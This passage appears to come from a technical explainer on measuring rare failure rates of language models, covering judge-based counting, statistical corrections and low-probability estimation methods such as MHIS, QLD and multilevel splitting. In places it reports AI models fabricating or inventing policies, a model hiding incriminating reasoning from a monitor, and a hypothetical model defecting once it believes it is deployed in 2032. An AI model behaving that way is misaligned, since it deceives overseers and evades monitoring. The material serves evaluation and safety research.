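At low rates, then, false positives distort the estimate far more than missed cases do. Even a judge that missed half of the real cases would only halve the estimate. When Pinterest measures how often users see content that breaks its rules, it therefore tunes its judge's prompt to minimise false positives, provided that sensitivity stays acceptable (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

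The false-positive rate f can't be calculated from overall accuracy alone. OpenAI's deception monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of deceptive and honest examples, but it flagged only 180 of the 102,443 answers, so its false-positive rate on those prompts was at most about 0.18%. A rate of 8% would have produced about 8,000 false flags. Some of the monitor's errors on the small set could have been deceptive examples it missed, and its sensitivity on the 102,443 prompts is unknown.

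### Correcting for the judge statistically

Solving the equation above for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives 0.0001, the true rate. But the evaluator has to know f, and usually estimates it from a sample of outputs labelled by both people and the judge. Among 10,000 harmless outputs, the judge would wrongly flag 10 on average. If it flagged 13, the corrected rate would be −0.02%, which is impossible. If it flagged 7, the corrected rate would be 0.04%, more than four times the true rate.

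Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, with n outputs that only the judge has labelled, n₀ human-labelled harmless outputs and n₁ human-labelled real cases, it is

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)²

With n = 1,000,000, n₀ = 10,000 and n₁ = 100, the standard error is about 0.00035, or 3.5 times the true rate. Nearly 99% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about f, so most human labels should go to harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues automate this choice by labelling 10 examples of each kind first and using the results to divide the remaining labels. But no division helps enough here, because reducing the error from the middle term to a tenth of the true rate would take more than ten million human labels.

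These corrections work much better for common events. In one case, about 200 labelled examples are enough to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, which may be precise enough for measuring a model's accuracy on an exam. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when f is at least about a tenth of the measured rate, and otherwise report the uncorrected rate.

Several newer methods combine human and judge labels differently. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, starts with the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it for the difference between the judge's flag rate in that sample and in the full set. In the example, the judge's verdicts have a correlation of only 0.27 with the truth, so using them lowers the variance by at most about 7% compared with human labels alone, however many outputs the judge labels. With 10,000 random human labels, the relative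 error is about 100% without the judge and 96% with it.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate θ, r and f together, keeping r and f within ranges that the human labels make plausible. A version that also groups outputs by the judge's confidence had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative they tried, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. Even if that gain carried over to rare failures, it would reduce a 96% relative error only to about 80%.

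For developers who need only a pass or fail result, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead of the estimate. To test whether θ is below α, the evaluator tests whether the flagged share is below f + (r − f)α. For a threshold of 0.0001 in the example, the evaluator must distinguish a flagged share of 0.00109 from the 0.00100 that a model with no failures would produce, which still requires a very precise value of f.

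Measuring a judge's overall quality does not reveal this problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or r − f in the notation used here. A low J makes any correction unstable. The judge in the example has an excellent J of 0.899, but the correction is still useless because the true rate is so low.

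Fiedler also warns about comparing models using a single measurement of r and f. Sharing these values across models saves labels, but a judge may not be equally good on all of them. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and a comparison with shared values ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

Based on the models' written reasoning, the monitor raised about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If that halved the monitor's sensitivity for Astra, the two models' true rates could be almost the same. The card doesn't show that this happened, but the counts alone can't rule it out.

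### Reviewing the flags

Having people check the outputs the judge flags works far better than a statistical correction. In the example, experts would read about 1,090 flagged outputs and find the 90 real cases among them. This would give an estimated rate of 0.00009, with a relative error of about 11%. Reading 10,000 random outputs would take about nine times as much work and turn up one real case on average.

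OpenAI did something similar on a small scale with o1, sorting the 180 flags partly by the reasons the monitor gave. In 91 cases the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it, in 43 it had knowingly made something up, and the other 46 were relatively harmless. Counting only knowing fabrication gives a rate of 0.04%, about a quarter of the rate for all 180 flags.

Review also shows whether the judge detects the intended event. Reichherzer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write secure code, and tested it on a function that reads a settings file. An insecure version could let a malicious file run code. In 150,000 attempts by two versions of the model, 13 functions passed the ordinary tests but failed the security test. All 13 used the safe method of reading the file and failed only because they didn't handle the resulting error correctly. The security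 test failures were counted correctly, but none of them demonstrated the dangerous behaviour.

Reviewing the flagged outputs cannot find the cases the judge missed. In the example, the roughly 999,000 unflagged outputs contain 10 real cases, about one in 100,000. Checking 1,000 unflagged outputs would almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate among unflagged outputs would then be 0.3%, thirty times the rate being measured.

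Missed cases can be far more common than that. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge used to monitor AI agents that handle transactions, and estimates its sensitivity at around 20%. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained real defects. The paper concludes that a judge's reported rate of 0% doesn't bound the true rate without independent human labels. If the sensitivity r is known, the rule of three can be adjusted for it. When the judge flags none of n outputs, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/(rn), which is 15/n for a judge that catches one case in five.

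Evaluators can estimate the judge's sensitivity by planting known failures, though these may be easier to spot than natural ones. They can also use the judge's score to choose which outputs people read. Pinterest selects items with a probability that rises with a risk score and the number of views, but never falls to zero. This applies importance sampling to the labelling budget, and can find missed cases among items with middling scores. A missed case with a very low score will rarely be selected, but has a large effect on the estimate when it is.

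### When counting becomes unaffordable

The table gives the number of outputs that plain sampling needs with a perfect judge and one output per query.

| Rate | No hits, to put the upper limit at this rate | Relative error of 32% (10 hits) | Relative error of 10% (100 hits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
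| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 million | 100 million |

A test of the size in the second column will probably produce hits unless the true rate is well below the limit. For a 90% chance of seeing no hits, the true rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit.

False positives increase the number of outputs needed. With the judge from the example and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, getting a relative error of 10% without reviewing the flags would take about 13 million outputs instead of 1 million, even if the evaluator knew r and f exactly.

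The 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues used would be enough to estimate rates as low as about 1 in 13,000 with a relative error of 10%. Smaller samples give this precision only for more common outputs. Reichherzer and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B before and after security training on a one-line task, checking a secret token without leaking information through timing. Two thousand outputs from each version typically contained no failures, and it took roughly 350,000 in total to show that the training had made failures rarer. With 1,024 outputs per target, they saw no failures for 30 of 49 targets whose failure rates they had measured with larger samples.

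Counting becomes impractical soonest when every query needs its own estimate. The repeated-sampling test by Angell and colleagues took more than 15 million outputs, and it could still easily miss a query that elicits the output with probability 0.0001. Measuring probabilities of one in a million to within 10% for the same 313 queries would take about 31 billion outputs per model.

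## Rare deterministic outputs: searching for the inputs that trigger them

When the share of queries that trigger the output under greedy decoding is too small to estimate by plain sampling, an evaluator can search for triggering queries instead. But Parulekar and Liu point out that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. To estimate the share from the triggering queries found, the evaluator must reweight them by importance sampling.

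Wu and Hilton gave the problem a precise form. Given a query distribution D that someone can specify formally and a target token t, the task is to estimate

triggering share = Pr[Mₜ(x) > Mⱼ(x) for every other token j], with x drawn from D

where Mⱼ(x) is the logit of token j after the query x.

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to prevent rare but catastrophic behaviour in AI systems. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives deceptive alignment as one motive, where a model behaves well in training and badly once deployed. ARC's idea is to design a query distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model might meet in deployment, and then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on queries from that distribution.

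### The test bed

Wu and Hilton tested three transformer language models, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each of the eight query distributions produces inputs of a fixed length, with every token drawn independently. One consists of random hexadecimal characters, another of random English words, and a third of random Python tokens ending in a colon. For example, one could ask how often random hexadecimal characters make the model predict a particular English word.

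To find the true shares, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random queries from each distribution and counted how often each token ranked first. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with shares between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was allowed computation equivalent to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would find the most common targets 0.66 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times.

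The shares treated as true are estimated from counts of hits, so they are imprecise at the bottom of the range. Parulekar and Liu calculate that at a share of 10⁻⁹, the 2³² queries produce about four hits on average, with a relative error of about 48%. A token needs five hits to exceed the lower limit, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for five hits runs from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. For a single target that rare, an estimate could be twice the measured share and still be correct.

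### Reweighting each position separately

Both of Wu and Hilton's search methods sample from a proposal distribution q that favours queries that produce the target token, and weight each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the query's probability under D.

The simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent but changes how likely each one is at each position. ITGIS requires a score for how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the target's logit. To get these scores, the program represents the query as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and computes the gradient of the target's logit with respect to that table. Each entry in the gradient approximates how much the logit would change if the entry's token were placed at its position. A 20-token query has nearly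 a million entries, and one forward and one backward pass through the model compute them all, whereas trying each token in turn would take far too many model runs.

The score sᵢ(v) of token v at position i is the average of its gradient entry over queries drawn from q. The proposal at that position is

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v) / T)

and the weight of a hit is the product of pᵢ(xᵢ)/qᵢ(xᵢ) over all positions.

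This definition is circular because q and the scores depend on each other, so the program works in rounds. It starts with q = p, draws a batch of queries, averages their gradients into scores, computes a new q, and draws the next batch from that. Each query's weight uses the version of q it was drawn from, so hits from every round can count towards the estimate.

T is a temperature, but it has nothing to do with the decoding temperature, which stays at 0. It controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, with original probabilities of 99% and 1% and scores of 0 and 2. The proposal draws the rarer token 1.5% of the time at T = 5, 6.9% at T = 1 and 99.6% at T = 0.2. A high temperature therefore leaves the method close to plain sampling. A low one produces more hits but makes their weights more uneven: at T = 0.2, any hit with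 the common token in that position has its weight multiplied by 221. ARC notes that this form of q is the one that maximises

average score − T × KL(q‖p)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p. T is in effect the price of moving.

### When the tokens interact

ITGIS works badly when one token's effect depends on another token. ARC's example is a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens of the query are the same.

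For example, suppose each query is five pairs of random letters, such as QF MM AT ZC RB. The target's logit equals the number of pairs whose letters match, and the highest of the other logits is always 4.5. The model outputs the target only when all five pairs match, so the share of queries that trigger it is (1/26)⁵, or about 1 in 12 million.

For any letter at any position, the gradient entry is 1 if the other letter in the pair is the same and 0 otherwise. The average over random queries is 1/26 for every letter. Because all the scores are equal, q stays the same as p and ITGIS becomes plain sampling, with a 0.55% chance of finding a hit in 65,536 draws.

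Lowering the temperature doesn't help. With T below about 0.04, chance differences between letters in one batch can grow from round to round until each pair settles on a single letter. The method then draws the same string, perhaps QQ MM AA ZZ RR, nearly every time. Every draw triggers the target, but the string is only one of the 12 million that do, so the estimate is 12 million times too low.

### Walking through whole queries

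Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the query as a whole, using the target's actual logit:

q(x) = p(x) × exp(Mₜ(x) / T) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This q does not split into separate distributions for each position, so the program can't draw from it directly. Instead it starts from an ordinary query and takes a random walk, repeating three steps:

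1. Pick one position at random.
2. Compute the gradient at that position and draw a replacement token, favouring tokens that should raise the target's logit.
3. Run the model on the edited query x′, and move to it with probability min(1, [q(x′) φ(x | x′)] / [q(x) φ(x′ | x)]). Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

Here φ(x′ | x) is the probability that the second step turns x into x′. Wu and Hilton adapted that step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that finds jailbreak prompts. A jailbreak search only tries to raise the score, but the third step sometimes accepts edits that lower it and sometimes rejects edits that raise it, so that the walk eventually visits each query in proportion to q(x). Z appears in both q(x′) and q(x), so it cancels and the walk can run without computing it.

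In the example with pairs of letters, the gradient at any position identifies the letter that would complete the pair. At T = 0.25, the walk chooses that letter 69% of the time. Once the walk settles, all five pairs match on 15% of its steps, compared with 1 in 12 million random queries.

The weight of a hit is p(x)/q(x) = Z × exp(−Mₜ(x)/T). In the example, Z is 269 and every hit has a logit of 5, so each hit has a weight of 269 × exp(−20), or 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying this weight by the 15% of steps that are hits gives 8.4 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 12 million, which is the correct share.

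In practice the evaluator has to estimate Z, which is difficult at a low temperature. One way is to use the walk itself. The weights average to 1 under q, so 1/Z is the average of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over the queries the walk visits. At T = 0.1, 99.4% of the steps in the example are hits, and the walk almost never returns to queries with three or fewer matching pairs, which make up nearly all of D and contribute most of that average. A run of 65,536 steps would usually put the triggering share at about 0.8%, nearly 100,000 times too high. The other way is to average exp(Mₜ(x)/T) over ordinary random queries. At T = 0.1, this usually gives an estimate at least 100 times too low, because the few queries that dominate the average are too rare to appear in the sample.

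The problem at T = 1 is too few hits, an average of 0.6 in 65,536 steps. An evaluator can tune the temperature on targets common enough to check by plain sampling, but the best temperature for these may not be the best for rarer targets.

Consecutive queries in the walk differ by at most one token, so 1,000 hits from one walk carry less information than 1,000 independent hits. The first part of the walk also depends on where the walk started, so the evaluator should discard it.

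On the test bed, both search methods did better overall than the alternatives Wu and Hilton tried. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models, and MHIS did better on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions and more likely to respond to combinations of tokens.

### When the search finds nothing

Importance sampling adds up the weights of the hits, so a run with no hits gives an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu found that both methods often gave estimates of zero on the rarest targets, even though the methods can in principle be unbiased.

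Finding no hits in a search is also weaker evidence that an output is rare than finding none by plain sampling. If 65,536 random queries produce no hits, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.005%. It gives no limit when the queries come from a proposal, because the proposal may rarely or never produce the queries that trigger the target. Suppose one query in 100,000 triggers the target because it contains a particular date, while strings of punctuation raise the target's logit without ever making it the highest. The gradient could lead the search to punctuation, and the estimate would be zero even though the true share is 10,000 times that of the rarest targets in the test bed.

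With ITGIS, an evaluator can guard against this by drawing half of the queries from D and half from q, then weighting each query x by p(x) divided by the average of p(x) and q(x). No weight can then exceed 2. If neither half produces a hit, the 32,768 queries from D give a valid upper limit of about 0.009%, though this is far above the shares in the test bed.

Runs that do find hits can also be unreliable. A common check is the effective sample size,

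(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 99 hits have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 3.9, so the 100 hits are about as informative as four equally weighted ones. A low effective sample size is a clear sign of an unreliable estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence of a reliable estimate, because the formula leaves out the weights of hits the search never found. In the run that kept drawing QQ MM AA ZZ RR, all the weights would be nearly equal and the effective sample size close to its maximum, despite an estimate 12 million times too low.

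For some functions, search does no better than random guessing. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that changes unpredictably with any change to the input. Suppose the event is that the first 27 bits are all zero. A search has no gradient or partial success to guide it, so it needs about 134 million attempts on average. But we can estimate the probability without finding any such input. Treating the bits as fair coin tosses gives 2⁻²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million.

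ITGIS and MHIS are fairly simple search methods, and ARC says that more advanced ones, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better. Any such method still has to find queries that trigger the output. When it does, the developer gets those queries as well as an estimate, and can train the model on them to make the behaviour rarer.

### Making each step cheaper

Each step of MHIS needs a full forward and backward pass, even if the walk then rejects the edit. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a January 2026 workshop paper, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to avoid some of these passes with a technique called delayed acceptance. Their version first checks each edit with a gradient-based test that takes little compute, and runs the model only on the edits that the test accepts.

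*Delayed Acceptance Slice Sampling* (2025) gives the general rule for such a two-stage test. If a is the cheap approximation to q, the probability of accepting an edit from x to x′ is

min(1, a(x′)/a(x)) × min(1, [q(x′)/a(x′)] / [q(x)/a(x)])

for edits that are equally likely in both directions. The second factor corrects the errors of the first, so the walk still visits queries in proportion to q. Suppose an edit would halve q, but the approximation predicts a fall of only 20%. The edit passes the first test with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Overall the probability is 0.5, the same as without the cheap test, and the model has to run only 80% of the time.

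The approximation can also slow the walk. If it wrongly predicts that the edit will double q, the edit always passes the first test but passes the second with probability 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, which is half the ordinary acceptance probability. The two-stage probability is never higher than the ordinary one, so the walk moves on fewer of its steps, and the time saved on each step has to make up for that.

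On the one-layer model, the technique cut running time by 16.4% with about the same accuracy, which allows about 20% more steps in the same time. Cao and colleagues also report savings on the two- and four-layer models. The edits in MHIS already favour tokens with high gradients, so a gradient-based test may have few bad edits to reject.

When Cao and colleagues tested the original and faster methods on GPT-2, a larger model, both gave estimates far from the true values. They suggest that the estimates were too low because, for probabilities around 10⁻⁹, a walk limited to 2¹⁶ model calls rarely reaches the triggering queries and the effective sample size is tiny. If so, 20% more steps would make little difference.

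### Why the method needs each query's probability

ITGIS multiplies by p(x) and divides by q(x), so it needs the exact probability of each query under D. MHIS needs probabilities only up to a constant factor, because its acceptance rule uses only the ratio p(x′)/p(x). Both the probability and the ratio are easy to compute in the test bed, where tokens are independent, because a query's probability is a product and changing one token changes only one factor.

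Real conversations don't come with probabilities, but a developer with a log of a million conversations could treat the log as the distribution and give each one a probability of one in a million. Almost any edit to a conversation would then produce text that isn't in the log, so its probability would be zero and MHIS would reject it. The search could only reach conversations the developer already has, and it would be simpler to run the model on all of them.

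ARC suggests using a separate generative model as the query distribution. A language model trained on user queries can compute a probability for any text. ITGIS as defined would not apply, because tokens are not independent under such a model. MHIS could work in principle but would take more compute. Changing the fifth token of a 50-token query alters the probabilities of the 45 tokens after it, so each edit would require running the query model as well as the model under test.

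The estimate would also apply to queries sampled from the query model, not to those of real users. If users send a triggering query with probability 10⁻⁸ but the query model assigns it 10⁻¹², that query's contribution to the estimate is 10,000 times too small. Such errors are hard to detect because checking a probability of 10⁻⁸ would take a log of hundreds of millions of user queries.

Eshra and colleagues avoid the difficulty by searching over the random numbers that generate a query. They draw a vector of numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed formula converts it into one point for each position in the prompt. The points lie in the embedding space of a second model, where each token has its own location, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. The search edits the random numbers, whose probabilities are known exactly, so it never needs the probability of a prompt.

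The method works in stages. To estimate how often a response exceeds a given length, the program draws a set of random vectors and keeps a fixed fraction, say the 10% with the longest responses. It then runs a random walk from those vectors to produce a new set, rejecting any move to a response shorter than the cut-off, and again keeps the top 10%. If 30% of the set after two such rounds exceeds the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. The method needs only the model's responses, not its logits or gradients, so Eshra and colleagues could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as to ten open models, in some cases with as few as 200 queries.

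The stages require a graded measure, such as length, to identify which responses are closer to the target. A judge that returns only yes or no can't guide the search because it scores all failed responses the same. The estimates also varied substantially with the choice of second model, since each model turns the same random numbers into different prompts.

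## Rare deterministic outputs: estimating from the model's activations

A search that finds no query that triggers the output gives an estimate of zero. An evaluator can instead run the model on ordinary queries, none of which triggers the output, and use the model's activations to estimate how often other queries from the distribution would trigger it.

Each layer of a model turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another, and the last list determines the logits. In the models that Wu and Hilton tested, the last list has 512 numbers, and multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives the 48,262 logits. The activations show how close a query came to producing the target, even when it didn't produce it. Wu and Hilton fit a probability distribution to the activations or logits from ordinary queries, then calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region where the target has the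 highest logit. They call this activation extrapolation.

### Fitting a bell curve

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) uses one number per query, the margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest of the other logits. The model outputs the target when the margin is above zero. The evaluator measures the margin on random queries, computes its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes a normal distribution:

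triggering share ≈ Pr[N(μ, σ²) > 0]

If the mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is about 1 in 3.5 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shape. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a probability of about 1 in 1,500, which is 2,300 times higher. We could distinguish these two curves by plain sampling, because a 1-in-1,500 event is common enough to count, but not two curves that differ only beyond the range of the sample.

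*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports this problem in real logits, where a normal distribution fitted to the bulk did not describe the tails well. In their experiments, Wu and Hilton used a formula similar to the normal tail, with four constants fitted to the true shares. GLD still did barely better than giving every target the same estimate.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different queries. For example, suppose the parts are single numbers, a and b, and the model outputs the target when a + b is above 6. Three queries give the pairs (1, 0), (2, 3) and (4, 1). Their sums are 1, 5 and 5, so no query produces the target. Pairing every a with every b gives nine combinations. Only 4 + 3 is above 6, so the estimate is 1/9.

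On a real model, the method has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random queries and record the last activation for each.
2. Whiten the activations. This means changing the coordinates so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the likeliest activation to produce the target.
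4. Split each activation into a, its component along that vector, and b, everything else.
5. Pair every a with every b, and compute the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

With 65,536 queries there are about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the random queries that Wu and Hilton ran to find the true shares. The program can count the combinations that produce the target without checking each one, because for a given b, the values of a that produce it form a single interval. It sorts the a values once, then looks up how many fall inside the interval for each b. The program can also reuse the same 65,536 activations for every target, whereas the input-search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, need a new search for each one.

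QLD gains most when a and b contribute equally to the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with independent, normally distributed a and b. When 1 in 100 million queries triggers the output, QLD needs about 10,000 queries to find a hit if a and b contribute equally, and about 28,000 if b contributes twice as much as a. If only a matters, recombining doesn't help, and QLD needs about 100 million queries, the same as plain sampling.

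### Where the independence assumption fails

Combining one query's a with another query's b gives the right answer only if a and b are independent, meaning that knowing a gives no information about b. Whitening ensures only that they are uncorrelated, a weaker condition.

Suppose a and b are both zero except on one query in 1,000, where each is either +3 or −3, with all four combinations equally likely. Their correlation is zero. If the target requires both to be +3, the true share is 1 in 4,000. But both are +3 in only 1 in 4 million of the recombined activations, so the estimate is 1,000 times too low.

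The estimate can also be too high. If large values of a and b always occur on different queries, the correlation is again zero and the estimate is still 1 in 4 million, but the true share is zero.

Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's estimates on the test bed were generally too high, especially for the rarest targets. Using more queries doesn't remove this error. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more than 65,536 queries, its accuracy improved at first but levelled off below that of the search methods.

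### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting treats a rare event as the last of a series of events, each fairly common once the one before it has happened. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels of the margin, ending at zero, then

Pr(margin ≥ 0) = Pr(margin ≥ L₁) × Pr(margin ≥ L₂ | margin ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(margin ≥ 0 | margin ≥ last level before 0)

With six levels and a probability of 0.1 at each, the product is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

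The staged method of Eshra and colleagues in the previous section is a form of splitting. A similar program for the margin could start with 1,000 random queries. At each level it would keep the 100 with the highest margins, copy them until there are 1,000 again, and spread the copies out with random walks that stay above the level.

If the walks make the copies nearly independent, each factor has a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product of all six has a relative error of about 23%. For the same precision, plain sampling would need about 18.5 million queries, while splitting with 100 steps per copy at each level would take about 600,000 model runs.

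Webb and colleagues used splitting in 2019 to estimate how often image classifiers fail. Wu and Hilton point out that the method still has to find images that cause the failure. A walk through images can take very small steps because pixel brightness varies continuously. Text is harder to walk through because it changes a whole token at a time. Eshra and colleagues avoid this difficulty by moving through the random numbers used to generate each prompt.

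Parulekar and Liu instead search the model's activations. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), has to find an activation that would produce the target, but not a query that would produce that activation. It starts with 2,000 activations recorded from ordinary queries and repeatedly raises the level so that about 40% survive each time. At that rate, it takes about 15 levels to reach a probability of one in a million. Between levels, the method moves each activation in 900 small steps. Each step combines random noise with a push towards more typical activations, and the method rejects any step that would take the activation below the current level.

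### The fitted model of the activations

GA-AMLS needs a formula for the distribution of activations to determine which ones are typical. Parulekar and Liu model each whitened coordinate as an independent Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom. The method therefore estimates the target's probability under this formula, which equals the triggering share only if the formula is accurate far out in the tails. QLD also assumes independence, but in GA-AMLS the assumption is an explicit part of a distribution that an evaluator can replace.

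To test how much the formula matters, Parulekar and Liu varied the thickness of the tails for 12 targets, with queries made of random hexadecimal characters. The number of estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low was zero with three degrees of freedom, one with five, six with ten, and 11 with a normal distribution. It was also zero with five degrees of freedom when they used a version of the formula in which extreme values tend to occur together. On two other query distributions, the choice made little difference. Each test used only one run per target, but the difference between zero and 11 is too large to be chance.

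Parulekar and Liu found little sign that the walks had too few steps, which would also produce bad estimates. In the runs they examined, an activation's score became nearly unrelated to its earlier values within tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 allowed.

Even with a good fit, the walk can reach activations that no text produces, and counting these as hits raises the estimate. QLD has the same problem, since many of its recombined activations may not correspond to any query.

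GA-AMLS is also slow. It takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD, and about three to seven times as long as the input-search methods.

### How to score an estimate

To compare methods, researchers need a score that works for shares from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Squared error is unsuitable because the most common targets dominate it. An estimate 10% off for a share of 10⁻⁵ has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while an estimate of zero for a share of 10⁻⁹ has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸.

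Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true share and p̂ is the estimate, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so an estimate ten times too low gives the same loss for a rare target as for a common one. It penalises underestimates more than overestimates, and is infinite when the estimate is zero.

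The search methods often return zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, which turns a zero into b, a small positive number. For each target, they chose the a, b and c that minimised the loss against the true shares of the other targets.

Parulekar and Liu object that an evaluator who needs an estimate doesn't have the true shares to fit such a correction. The correction also hides consistent errors. If a method's estimates were always 100 times too high, setting a to 0.01 would make them perfect. The corrected loss therefore measures how well the estimates could predict the true shares after calibration, not how accurate they are without it.

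Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, needs no correction:

p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high receive about the same penalty, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. A positive γ gives extra weight to the rarest targets.

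The table compares the two losses for a target with a true share of 10⁻⁷, using γ = 0 and the value of ε that Parulekar and Liu chose for α = 1.5.

| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | SPB loss, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 16.2 |
| Zero | infinite | 334 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods and α between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

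### Which method did best

The next table gives average losses (lower is better) on the four-layer model across all eight query distributions. The first column of results comes from Wu and Hilton, and the other two come from Parulekar and Liu, who used the same test bed.

| Method | Itakura–Saito, corrected | SPB, α = 1.5 | SPB, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every target | 2.62 | not tested | not tested |
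| GLD | 2.48 | not tested | not tested |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| ITGIS (input search) | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| MHIS (input search) | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Both search methods beat both activation methods on average in 2024, for all three model sizes, but the search methods came last in 2026. Part of the change comes from Parulekar and Liu fixing a bug in the original QLD code, but most of it probably comes from the scoring. A single estimate of zero for a share of 10⁻⁷ adds a loss of 334 at α = 1.5 and about 300,000 at α = 2, whereas Wu and Hilton's correction replaces every zero with a reasonable guess.

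The uncorrected scores are closer to what an evaluator would get in practice. They may still understate how useful search is, because an evaluator can see when a search has found nothing and use another method for that target.

Which of the two activation methods does better depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS did best on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did best on all three, because its estimates tend to be too high and overestimates are only lightly penalized at that setting.

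Errors in the true shares weaken the evidence for GA-AMLS. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with fewer than 20 or 50 hits in the 4.3 billion reference queries, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5 with all targets weighted equally. It still led when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining targets. GA-AMLS also had far more computing time than QLD in the comparison.

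Neither method is reliable for a single target. The standard deviation of the error across targets ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten for GA-AMLS and from 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD, depending on the model and query distribution. Repeated runs on the same target usually agreed closely, so an evaluator can't find these errors by running the method again.

### The case for estimating without a trigger

On the test bed, search can find many of the triggers. ARC worries more about triggers that no search would find. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until its input convinces it that the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies, such as an unlikely president, and keep behaving well.

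The testers could estimate the probability of this failure without producing a convincing article. They could randomise the president's name and the other details they are unsure of, so that some rare combination would be convincing. An algorithm that examines the model might then find three neurons that each respond to one detail and cause the failure when all three are active. It could estimate how often each neuron is active and combine the results without observing all three active together.

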